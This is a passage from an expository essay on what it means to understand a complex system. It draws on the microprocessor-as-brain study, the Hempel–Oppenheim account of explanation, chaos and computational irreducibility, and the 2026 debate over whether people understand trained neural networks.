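Two methods detected real features of the chip. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers in use, affect its accumulator, which collects results. When the chip was running Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but knowing that a processor has a clock explains little about how it computes.

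Jonas and Kording could judge these results because they knew what a good answer looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded instruction turns on the parts it needs, such as the registers or the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Computer science students learn this hierarchy in an ordinary course, but none of the methods came close to recovering it, even though Jonas and Kording had an exact copy of the chip from the start. They could find any future state of the chip by running the copy, and could record or change anything inside it. People who have a neural network's weights are in the same position.

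A common reply is that a chip is an unfair stand-in for a brain. The differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are mostly in the game cartridge, so a search of the chip for game-specific parts could find little, whereas an animal's skills are in its brain. Jonas and Kording themselves pointed out that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and that evolution does not work like a small team of designers. They also thought better experiments would have helped, such as disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single arithmetic operation.

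In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed trained networks as a fairer test. Their units behave somewhat like neurons, and some networks predict activity recorded in animals' brains quite well. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so researchers can't steer a method towards the answer they expect, and have to check its results by using them to predict the outcomes of new experiments. Some results from trained networks agree with those from the chip. In several studies Lindsay cites, units with strong, clear preferences mattered less to performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and were sometimes associated with worse performance.

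The reply makes it harder to draw conclusions about neuroscience from the chip. But it doesn't affect the point about copying, because if Jonas and Kording had chosen a more brain-like machine, an exact simulation of it would have been just as unhelpful by itself.

### Fixing a radio

Jonas and Kording got their idea from the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik, whose essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) makes fun of his own field. Lazebnik imagines biologists buying a large supply of identical radios. They sort the components by shape and colour, remove them one at a time, and shoot at the radios with metal particles to see what stops working. They might find a burnt-out component this way and replace it. But a radio can also fail because some components are out of tune, even when all of them are intact and in place. An engineer with a circuit diagram can fix that radio, unlike Lazebnik's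 biologists.

Repair is a better test than copying, but people can pass it without understanding much. They can swap a radio's parts until it plays, or throw it away and buy another. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, tried to rule out such shortcuts with a formal definition. To show that they understand a circuit, people must be able to name the smallest set of changes that would produce a new behavior others request. They must also work from a summary of limited length, so they can't store a simulation of the whole circuit and try one change after another.

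Gurushankar and Grover then proved that no algorithm can pass this test for every possible system. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given property. This limits general methods but doesn't prevent people from understanding particular systems. Gurushankar and Grover worked through several simple systems that pass the test, including the fast Fourier transform, a standard procedure for splitting a signal into frequencies.

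### Rebuilding from an explanation

When Feynman derived a result or an engineer repairs a radio from its diagram, they start from an account of the thing rather than the thing itself. This suggests a better version of the old standard: people understand how a system works if somebody could rebuild it from their account alone.

Jonas and Kording ran the Atari version of Donkey Kong on a simulation that copies the chip transistor by transistor. The simulation is evidence that somebody traced the wires carefully. Programmers can also write an emulator from the chip's manual, which lists what each instruction does to the registers and memory, without knowing where the transistors are. The emulator produces the same picture on the screen, which is evidence that the manual describes the instructions correctly.

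The person who wrote the emulator still couldn't say what happens when the adder loses a carry. Answering that would require rebuilding the chip from an account of its adders and gates. So anyone who claims to have rebuilt a system needs to specify the level, in Marr's sense, at which the new system matches the old one. At the algorithmic level, where Lindsay thinks most neuroscientists are looking for answers, a rebuilt system is much better evidence of understanding if damaging one of its parts makes it go wrong in the same way as the original does when the corresponding part is damaged.

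A patient programmer could build a network from a printout of its weights, but nobody would call the printout an explanation. An explanation therefore also has to be short and orderly enough for people to reason with. Gurushankar and Grover set a limit on its length in bits, and de Regt and Dieks's requirement that people can see consequences without calculating them has a similar effect. Neither gives a natural cut-off. Lindsay thinks it reasonable to expect that any trained network has some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activity, but admits that nobody can guarantee a satisfying one.

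A person can rebuild a system by following an account of it without understanding the system, just as someone can assemble a wardrobe by following the pictures. A successful rebuild is evidence that the account is correct, and that anyone who could write the account, or correct it when a rebuild fails, understands the system.

Copying a file of weights fails this standard, and so does re-running a training recipe, even if that takes great skill. Training a second network to imitate the first one's outputs also fails, because the second network's weights need as much explaining as the first's. Syn3.0 meets the standard in part. Its makers could state the function of about two-thirds of its genes, and they kept most of the others because cells died or grew badly without them.

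A large system can be tested one part at a time. Jonas and Kording suggest that people understand a brain region when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other accurately enough that a synthetic component could replace it. Researchers have completely rebuilt some small neural networks, but replacing a single part is a more realistic test for a large one.

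## Whether predicting a system shows that one understands it

Anyone who replaces part of a machine with a part built from an explanation of the original is predicting that the machine will work as before. Many people regard successful prediction as the real test of understanding. In the 1940s two philosophers went further and argued that explaining an event and predicting it are the same piece of reasoning.

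### An explanation as a late prediction

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the heat reaches the glass first and the tube expands. Once the mercury heats up, it expands much more than the glass did, and the column rises.

This explanation contains facts about the case (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) and general laws about how glass and mercury respond to heat. The drop and the rise follow from them by logic. Hempel and Oppenheim thought every explanation of this kind had the same form:

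C₁, …, Cₖ (the conditions)
L₁, …, Lᵣ (the laws)
therefore E (the event)

"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) requires an explanation to deduce a description of the event from testable, true premises, including at least one law that the deduction needs. The same argument is an explanation if given after the event and a prediction if given before it. The paper therefore holds that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, "the car turned over because a tyre burst" is only part of an explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

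Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), a history of the debate that followed, separates two claims in this thesis. The first is that every prediction could serve as an explanation, which would mean that a good record of predicting a system is enough to show that someone understands it. The second is that every explanation could have served as a prediction, which would mean that nobody understands a system they can't predict.

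### Tides, barometers and weather networks

Long before Newton, sailors knew how the tides vary with the moon's position and phase, and could use this to predict high water. Their reasoning fits Hempel and Oppenheim's form of explanation, with the regularity as the law and the moon's current position and phase as the condition. But they had no idea why the tides vary with the moon. Salmon suggests that if they thought they had an explanation, it was probably that God had put the moon there as a sign for sailors.

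A sharp fall in a barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm, because low atmospheric pressure causes both. Even a deduction from a law can fail to explain its conclusion. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow 17.3 metres long. We can use the same law of optics to calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length, but only the first calculation explains its result.

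Weather forecasters can now do on a much larger scale what the sailors did. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart 2025) describes 32 neural networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021. Each took in four variables, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, for points all over the globe at two recent times, along with information about terrain and sunlight. It then predicted the same variables for the next two time steps. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and by 2024 other networks were beating conventional models. Weyn's team used almost no meteorology, and a forecaster can use such a network to predict a storm correctly without being able to explain why it will happen.

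### Understanding the world through a model nobody understands

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can learn why things happen from a model whose workings they don't understand. In her view, the obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. She compares the inside of a network to a climate program's method of computing factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Programmers can write this calculation in several ways, and a climate scientist can understand the climate just as well without knowing which one they chose.

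But the climate scientist knows what a factorial is. Users of a network that reads handwritten digits know which function it computes only from the pictures they have tried. The network gives an answer for every possible picture, and there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of these, or about 10²³⁶, even counting only black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels.

Beisbart considers a forecaster who can train and run a weather network but knows nothing else about it. Beisbart writes out the network's forecast as an argument with two premises. The first gives today's readings, and the second is that tomorrow's weather depends on today's in the way the network's function f describes. For the argument to explain a storm, the second premise would also have to contain something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. It may well do so, but the forecaster can't tell, and so has no explanation to accept, justify or reason with.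 Beisbart thinks a person must do all three to understand why something happened.

The programmers of a conventional weather simulation, by contrast, had to write the physics into it themselves. They built the simulation around the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. Engineers also use these equations for water in a pipe.

Beisbart discusses an apparent exception. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the observed orbits of the planets, searched for a formula that matched what it had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network so that bodies exert forces on each other in pairs, and built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He agrees that scientists can use a network to find clues to an explanation if they investigate further.

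Others worry that scientists lose understanding as their predictions improve, as Mazviita Chirimuuta argued about neuroscience in 2021. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues estimated which way a monkey was moving its arm by averaging the preferred directions of neurons in its motor cortex, giving more weight to the more active ones. More recent decoders are neural networks, which are more accurate and much harder to follow. Chirimuuta points out that writing out their equations would not help much, because the equations are nonlinear and have far more terms than the earlier method.

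Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that there may be a trade-off between how well a model predicts and how easy it is to understand. But they argue that neuroscientists may learn more about the brain from a complicated model that needs a lot of interpretation than from a simple one. This seems right, provided somebody does the interpreting. Until then, the model's users are in much the same position as Beisbart's forecaster.

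None of this helps people who want to understand a network for its own sake. They are trying to explain the network itself, so there is no link between it and a separate phenomenon to be uncertain about. Their whole problem is that they don't know how the network works inside.

### Syphilis and evolution

Michael Scriven disputed the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction. He argued in 1959 that biologists can explain why existing species evolved but cannot predict which new species will evolve next.

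His best-known example is paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and according to Salmon, about 25 percent of them do. A doctor who knows only that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that the patient won't develop paresis. Yet if the patient does develop paresis, the doctor will explain it by the syphilis.

Carl Hempel replied that this explanation is incomplete. Nobody can win the Irish sweepstakes without buying a ticket, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why a particular person won. A complete explanation would also include whatever made this patient susceptible, and a doctor who had known that in advance could have predicted the disease. Salmon thought the patient's case was no objection to Hempel and Oppenheim's original claim, which concerned explanations from which the event follows with certainty. He considered it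 quite a strong objection to the broader claim, which includes statistical explanations.

Hempel and Scriven can both be right, because they have different comparisons in mind. Syphilis explains why a patient developed paresis when his uninfected brother didn't, but not why he developed it when another patient with syphilis didn't. A doctor who knows this can also predict that about 250 of every 1,000 untreated syphilis patients will develop paresis, that nobody without syphilis will, and that patients who get penicillin early enough won't.

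A biologist who understands evolution can't name the next species of finch, but can predict that heavy use of an antibiotic in a hospital will breed resistant bacteria. Explanations of single events in the distant past lead to fewer predictions. Cleland argues in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* that scientists often accept such explanations without any successful predictions, and that the predictions they do make are usually too vague to settle much. Perhaps some explanations of the past are hard to test by prediction. But they are a poor model for claims about a neural network, because anyone with the weights can rerun the network as often as they like.

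### The double pendulum

The doctor can blame a wrong forecast on a missing fact about the patient, but physicists can't explain a wrong forecast of a double pendulum that way. The double pendulum, which also came up in the 2026 dispute over neural networks, is a rod hanging from a pivot with a second rod hanging from its end. Physics students learn to derive its equations of motion. But if someone lifts it high and lets go, it tumbles erratically, and a second release from almost the same position soon looks completely different.

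This happens because small differences grow exponentially. If two releases start a small distance d₀ apart, the gap between them after a time t is roughly

d(t) = d₀ exp(kt)

where k, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which they separate. The formula works only while the gap is still small. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches D, setting d(t) equal to D gives the time at which it fails:

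t = (1/k) ln(D/d₀)

Suppose k is 7 per second, the experimenter can measure the starting angles to within 0.01 degrees (d₀), and a forecast is useless once it is off by 10 degrees (D). Then D/d₀ is 1,000, its natural logarithm is 6.9, and the forecast lasts 0.99 seconds. With an instrument a thousand times more precise, D/d₀ is a million and the forecast lasts 1.97 seconds. Another thousandfold improvement extends the forecast to 2.96 seconds.

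Each thousandfold improvement in the instrument's precision adds (ln 1,000)/k, or about one second, to the forecast, no matter how precise the instrument already was. A 10-second forecast would require knowing the starting angles to within 4 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. For a 20-centimetre rod, that means locating the tip to far less than the width of a proton.

Sanjuán (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*, calls 1/k the Lyapunov time and says it typically sets the horizon for predictions. He describes how Edward Ott's group trained a machine-learning system on data from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which physicists use to study turbulence. The group forecast the equation's behaviour eight Lyapunov times ahead without giving the machine-learning system the equation, so someone who had never heard of the equation could have made the same forecast from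 the data. By combining the machine-learning system with a conventional model, the group reached twelve Lyapunov times. Errors grow about 3,000-fold in eight Lyapunov times and 160,000-fold in twelve, so the combined forecast had to start out about 55 times as accurate to end with the same error.

Physicists show that they understand the double pendulum by making other predictions. They can calculate k from the equations, which tells them roughly how long a forecast will last. They can also show that some motions will never happen. Suppose two light rods of equal length, with equal weights at their ends, are released from rest at angles θ₁ and θ₂ from the vertical. In suitable units, the starting energy is −(2 cos θ₁ + cos θ₂). The lowest energy at which either rod can go over the top is −1, when the upper rod hangs straight down and the lower one points straight up. So if 2 cos θ₁ + cos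 θ₂ is greater than 1, neither rod can ever go over. If both rods are released at 60 degrees, the sum is 1.5, so a physicist can predict that neither will ever go over, even without being able to say where the pendulum will be in ten seconds or ten years.

### Systems with no shortcut

Better measurements would slightly extend the forecast for a pendulum, but other systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows the starting state exactly. In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram introduced the term *computational irreducibility* for systems whose outcome nobody can find much faster than by working through every step.

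His main examples are rows of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise 0. This rule does have a shortcut. Applying it twice makes each cell depend only on the cells two places away, because its own value counts twice and cancels out. Applying it four times makes each cell depend only on those four places away, and so on with each doubling. If the row starts with a single 1, we therefore know, without computing the steps between, that after 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰) it contains exactly two 1s, each 1,048,576 places from the original one.

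Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 110, which looks just as simple. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that, with the right starting row, it can carry out any computation a computer can. Together with Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, this implies that no procedure can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear.

Predicting a fixed number of steps also has limits. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers given enough extra time can solve problems they cannot solve with less. It follows that no single method can find the state of every program after t steps in time that grows only as a power of the number of digits in t. Such a method does exist for Rule 90 starting from a single 1.

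These theorems exclude shortcuts that work for every program. They leave open whether a particular program has one, so they do not show that any particular trained neural network is irreducible. Such questions can be very hard to settle. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether computing the nth value in the middle column of another rule, Rule 30, always takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n.

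Rule 110 is short enough to memorise, and a person who has done so knows exactly what each cell does and how the cells interact. If understanding required predicting every detail without running the system, this person might never understand it. We could reply that knowing the rule is not enough for understanding, and Cook's proof supports this. He found patterns that travel along the row intact, worked out what happens when they collide, and arranged collisions that carry out a computation. Someone who knows about these patterns can predict a good deal that someone who knows only the rule would have to find by running it.

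In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that one can also describe some of these systems more coarsely by treating blocks of cells as single cells and dropping some of the detail. Even an irreducible system can be predictable at this coarser level. So irreducibility limits how much detail anyone can predict from an explanation, but it doesn't make explanation pointless.

### Predicting what would happen if something changed

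Philosophers of science responded to the counterexamples largely by dropping prediction from their theories of explanation. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas thinks this was a mistake. She sees explanations as tools for coming up with new predictions, though she doesn't try to revive Hempel and Oppenheim's thesis.

Galileo's theory of projectiles explained why a cannon shoots furthest at an elevation of 45 degrees, which gunners already knew, and also predicted something he thought perhaps nobody had ever observed. In modern notation, and ignoring air resistance, the range is (v²/g) sin 2θ, where v is the speed of the shot and θ is the elevation. The range is greatest at 45 degrees and symmetrical around it, so a shot at 40 degrees should land as far away as one at 50. At 100 metres per second, both land about 1,005 metres away, compared with 1,020 metres at 45 degrees.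 If the theory had accounted only for what gunners already knew, it would have been hard to tell from a story made up afterwards.

Not every new prediction tests understanding, since the sailors could also predict next year's tides. James Woodward's (1997) account of explanation helps to separate predictions that test understanding from those that do not. In his account, explaining something means tracing what it depends on. People must in principle be able to use the relation to change the outcome, and it must still hold when various other things change. This is close to Ylikoski's idea of answering what-if questions.

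A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause one. Sawing a flagpole in half halves its shadow, but the pole doesn't grow when the shadow lengthens in the evening. Although nobody can move the moon, we can use Newton's theory to work out that if it were twice as far away, its part of the tide would be about an eighth as high, because the effect falls with the cube of the distance. Sailors could not have worked this out from their tide records.

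Weyn's weather networks take the terrain as an input, so a forecaster could enter a map with the Alps flattened and get a forecast. That forecast might be right, but the networks' success on ordinary days is little evidence that it is, because the data included no days without the Alps. A meteorologist who understands how air flows over mountains has a reason to expect particular changes, and can say which of the networks' answers look wrong.

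This leaves a weaker link between prediction and understanding than Hempel and Oppenheim proposed, but it still requires more than a good forecasting record. People who understand how a system works can use their explanation to predict the kind of behaviour it covers, including how that behaviour would change if somebody interfered with the system. The predictions may be rough, as in de Regt and Dieks's example of the heated gas, or they may be about frequencies, as with paresis, or limits, as with the pendulum.

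People have to state what an explanation covers in advance, and test it on cases they have not yet looked at. Otherwise they could cheat by narrowing its scope to the predictions that came true. For a language model that picks its words at random, an explanation can cover the probability of each word, and how those probabilities would shift if someone changed the prompt or switched off some units, but not exactly which word comes next.

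## The dispute over whether its designers understand a neural network

In May 2026, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel argued in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that people already understand neural networks, and that those who deny it are spreading mysticism. Philosophers use the word *mysterianism* for the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to take the same view of machines that people designed.

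The main reply is that designers know what a network is for and what arithmetic it does, but don't know the method it uses. Lillicrap and Kording had already gone further in 2019, when they suspected that a network good enough to play Go or recognise images might have no method that anyone could state briefly.

### What the designers know

In their preprint, Guest and colleagues list three things that people know about every network: its structure, because they designed and built it; what it is for; and the function it is "asked to approximate", meaning which output they want for each input. They add that every computational system, from a pendulum to a database, sometimes does things that nobody can predict or control, and that experts understand these systems anyway.

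Other scholars have made similar arguments. In 2023 the magazine *Communications of the ACM* printed a claim that nobody understands how large AI models work, and Hill replied in *Bigger than a Blackbox* that deep learning is a "complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box". Vannacci (2026) argued in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that nobody fully knows how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers designed language models and know their operating principles.

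A researcher's surprise at what a model does doesn't by itself show that she doesn't understand it. Nobody can say offhand what a search of a million customer records will return, and physicists can explain why they can't forecast a double pendulum for long. But a database engineer can predict that deleting an index, the lookup table that speeds up searches, would slow some searches without changing which records they return. The designers of a language model can't tell from its design which questions it would start to get wrong if somebody deleted its thirtieth layer.

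Designers do know the three things on the list, but the third is less informative than it looks, because a network may not compute the function it was supposed to approximate. Lu, Shin and colleagues knew all three things about every network they trained to compute |x|, but they still had to check whether each one had died, returning the same constant for every input. A language model's trainers have only samples of text, and nobody can write down the target function, because that would mean listing the right probability of every next word after every possible text.

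People who disagree with Guest and colleagues also object to the word "built". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown", and concludes that researchers have to study them much as natural scientists study nature. Gyges finds it odd that engineers have to reverse-engineer something they made, and explains that gradient descent filled in all the details without producing an explanation of them. "Grown" is a bit strong, since engineers chose every operation in the network. Still, people can make something without knowing how it works, as brewers did when they made beer without knowing about yeast.

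Vannacci makes the bolder claim that the known mechanism, "statistical optimization of token prediction", is enough to explain what language models do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of reasoning the "Re-description Fallacy". Describing a model as a next-token predictor, or as a lot of matrix multiplication, can't settle questions about what inside it causes its behavior. For instance, two models may have had the same training objective, yet only one adds long numbers correctly. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference between them, just as syphilis can't explain why one infected patient developed paresis and another didn't. Vannacci mainly argues that good answers don't prove human-level intelligence, and accepts that the steps behind a model's output are hard to retrace.

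### One logistic regression and a billion of them

The most interesting argument in the preprint starts from *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With one input x, the formula is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(wx + b)))

where w and b are numbers fitted to the data. This is a network unit like those described earlier, except that its fixed rule squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Lecturers often introduce networks this way. The University of Amsterdam's *Neural Networks*, for example, describes a network as a collection of interconnected logistic regression units. Statisticians certainly understand logistic regression. So, Guest and colleagues ask, if we understand one unit, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?"

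One difference is in what the units can compute. Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients whose blood sugar, x, is dangerously low (below 4 millimoles per litre) or dangerously high (above 10). In a single logistic regression on x, the probability either rises with x all the way or falls all the way, so it can flag one group or the other but never both. Three units can do it:

A = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 10)))
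B = 1/(1 + exp(−10(4 − x)))
p = 1/(1 + exp(−(10A + 10B − 5)))

A patient at 7 gets a probability of 0.7 percent, and patients at 3 and at 15 both get 99.3 percent.

The gap widens quickly with more inputs. There are 65,536 possible rules for turning four yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. Across all possible weights, a single unit can compute only 1,882 of them, while a network with one layer of 16 units between input and output can compute all of them. With five inputs, a single unit can compute 94,572 of about 4.3 billion rules. The University of Toronto's *Neural Networks* accordingly treats logistic regression as a tiny network, and adds a layer between input and output "to get a real one".

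Computer scientists have proved that large enough networks, run in a loop, can in principle carry out any computation. Nobody knows how many of these computations gradient descent can find. Lindsay describes the range of algorithms that networks can implement as vast and largely unexplored. A person can understand a single unit without knowing which of these algorithms a particular network uses.

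Guest and colleagues could answer that the formula and the weights are enough to understand the blood sugar network, and they would be right. One unit detects high values, another detects low ones, and the third responds to either. But this description isn't in the formula for logistic regression, and somebody had to work it out from the numbers, which takes a minute for three units. The formula and weights of a large language model are just as available, yet nobody has worked out such a description for more than a small part of one.

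Physicists were once in a similar position with gases. By the mid-nineteenth century they had long known how one particle moves and how two collide, but not why heat flows from a hot gas to a cold one when every collision could equally well happen in reverse. Ludwig Boltzmann and others worked out that this happens because a large number of molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways with the heat spread out than with it concentrated. Nobody would have found this by studying one molecule more closely, which is a good reason to reject the inference from understanding one unit to understanding many.

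The theory of gases is not a reason to expect that someone will find an equally neat theory of a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording considered whether brains could be explained in the way gases are, and thought the two were too different. The atoms of a gas are all alike, can swap places without effect, and have short memories, so a few quantities such as temperature and pressure summarise them well. Each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth. The weights of a trained network are more like brain cells in this respect, because swapping two at random will usually change what the network computes.

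### "What we do not understand is the data"

Guest and colleagues do admit that we don't understand one thing, the data "compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly, inside the model". They think the main change since the 1980s is the amount of data. They cite a data set of nine thousand items in 1988, the 14 million images of ImageNet, and by 2025 more or less everything on the internet. In their view, a network holds such data much as a database does. They argue that only science can explain the data or the world it came from, and that fitting a statistical model to the data doesn't, whether the model is one logistic regression or a billion.

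This agrees with Beisbart's conclusion that a forecaster with an accurate weather network can't yet explain the weather. But the people the preprint criticises mostly want to explain the network, and how the data is stored matters for that purpose.

There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One network might store them as a table, another might add column by column and carry, as children learn to do, and a third might add by rotating around a circle, as language models appear to. All three hold the same data and return the same answers. The table has no entry for 250 + 371, but the column adder may get it right. One wrong entry in the table makes one sum wrong, whereas a column adder that loses the carry from its units column gets wrong all 4,500 sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more.

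A person could know every item of data inside a network and still be unable to predict how it will answer new questions or behave when part of it fails, because the data doesn't determine which algorithm compresses it. If Guest and colleagues count that algorithm as part of what we don't understand, they have conceded the point at issue. Otherwise, their account is incomplete because it omits the algorithm.

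In an earlier paper on a related problem, *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) questioned the habit of inferring from a model's performance what it represents or which algorithm it uses. The table and the column adder show why such inferences need care, since nobody could tell them apart by testing them on the 10,000 sums. But the warning implies that there is a fact about which algorithm a network uses, and that knowing the network's task and score isn't enough to find it out.

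The preprint also claims that networks, as "turbo-charged statistical models", can provide only correlations. Gyges accepts that a language model is "just statistics" but thinks the phrase misleads, because most people picture one or two numbers, whereas a model contains billions of them, all connected. Knowing that a model is statistical tells us almost nothing about that particular model. A network that adds by rotation got its weights from correlations in text, but it still applies a procedure to two new numbers, and a person can describe and test that procedure like any other.

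Hill is right that a network needn't divide up the world as we do. Hill suggests that people who look inside a dog classifier are puzzled because no unit seems to stand for a wet nose or for fur, and there is no reason why one should. Past societies explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody would expect a network to rediscover those. But an explanation can use unfamiliar concepts, provided that people can learn them. Nobody adds by rotating around a circle, for example, yet researchers were able to find that method in a network and explain it to others.

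In an Italian mailing-list thread, *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a reader objected to the preprint over reproducibility. He agreed that there is no mystery, since anyone who runs the formulas again gets the same result. But he thought that a giant network, unlike a pendulum or a database, is comprehensible without being reproducible, because neither a person at home nor a university can do the billions of billions of calculations that training takes. He evidently meant repeating the training. An AI company can afford to do that, but it doesn't learn what the network's parts do by training it again.

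### How much the two sides agree on

This reply is compatible with much of the preprint. Understanding a network at the top and bottom of Marr's levels is real and important, and nobody understands the brain that way. The reply also doesn't imply that the methods inside networks are beyond human understanding or involve anything non-physical.

Our ignorance of those methods also doesn't imply that language models might be conscious, or that psychologists could use them as stand-ins for human subjects. Guest and colleagues worry about conclusions like these, which people on both sides can reject.

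Guest and colleagues say the view they oppose is popular because people have co-opted the word "understanding" to sell AI through mystification. Some probably have, since an air of mystery makes a product sound powerful. But companies can also have a motive to claim that AI is understood. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, responding to advocates of AI safety guidelines, told British parliamentarians that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, researchers at the leading AI companies who work on this problem publicly rejected the claim. Because people can profit from either answer, motives don't help much in deciding which is true.

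### Short code and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording agree with Guest and colleagues about the training code and with the other side about the trained network. They also give a reason to think that people may remain ignorant of the trained network's methods.

Lillicrap and Kording's reason is *incompressibility*, which they illustrate by comparing noughts and crosses with Go. A player can rank the three rules for noughts and crosses by importance. The rules of good play in Go have a heavy tail, meaning that however many a player has learned, the remaining rules would together improve her play a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording guess that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games of Go, from 800 moves with 100 options each. A rule that excluded half of them would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

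They expect a system with broader abilities to be even harder to summarise. People can recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know much more than a few bytes about each. They also seem to store over a megabyte of information about their own language alone, about as much as a long novel contains. Approximate descriptions don't avoid the problem, because heavily compressed systems tend to perform badly at complicated tasks. The argument allows for exceptions where the world itself is simple, such as the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we turn our heads, for which scientists have good models.

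"Incompressible" can mean two things here, and Go illustrates the difference. In information theory, the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, perfect play in Go is very simple, because a program about a page long can follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose a move that leads to a win. The program would play noughts and crosses instantly, but would need longer than the remaining life of the Sun to choose its first move in Go. The weights of some Go networks are simple in the same sense. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from its rules alone, by playing against itself. Anyone with the code, the same random numbers and enough computers could in principle regenerate its weights exactly.

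The messiness of the world doesn't explain why a self-taught Go network is hard to summarise, because all the information in the network comes from the rules, the training code and some random numbers. But nobody has a description of good play that is both short and quick to use. The original argument is stronger for language models, because no program could work out from first principles that clowns hold balloons.

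Length may also be the wrong thing to worry about. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a short reply to Lillicrap and Kording, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) imagine a network with only 1,000 weights and training code of 10,000 lines. They argue that programmers would still understand the code better, because programmers can describe it at every level, from the single instruction to the whole program, and can trace how a mistake at one level affects the others. This seems right. The account of the 6502 chip that students learn would also be long if written out for all 3,510 transistors, but its layers let a person think about the adder without thinking about the rest.

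Ierusalem and Senin propose an odd standard instead. They write that we understand neural networks once somebody can tell us that the best model for a task has 100 layers and we can answer that it has 101. That would take an excellent theory of training recipes, but a person could have such a theory and still not know what any of the layers does.

In the worst case Gyges describes, training would make a system so efficient that the only correct explanation of anything it did would be the whole system. Networks have not been close to that limit. Engineers compressed the image-recognition networks from millions of parameters to about 100,000.

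A network might also contain many small methods and no general one. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that this is the usual result of training. A network can fit its data in many ways, and training tends to produce a patchwork first. Once the network's predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace the patches with a single structure, and this typically happens only when something strongly favours simpler solutions. On this view, whether a compact account exists depends on the ability and on how the network was trained, so an interpreter could succeed completely with one ability and find only a long list of special cases behind another.

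### Writing a network directly

Lillicrap and Kording imagined an "intermediate language" that would let people write a network for Go or image recognition directly, so attempts to do this are a test of their argument. In the autumn of 2026, several groups had language models write the weights of small networks. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, had a language model write a network that plays Go on a small board.

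Image recognition went much worse. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network that reads handwritten digits. Astra had to write every weight in a single reply, without seeing any images. In each of three runs, it designed a first layer that detects ink in certain regions and strokes, and a second layer that compares the result with several versions of each digit. Across the runs, its networks read 49.6 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. They recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. A trained network of the same shape reads 96.7 percent correctly.

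Goworek and colleagues also tried a method that needs no network. It compares each image with the average picture of each digit, and it scored 82.0 percent. The averages give very little insight into how reading works, but they contain information about how people write their 9s, which Astra had to guess. The balloon argument would lead us to expect this result. But random guessing scores 10 percent, so general knowledge of digits helped quite a lot, and three attempts by one model don't show how well a better description could do.

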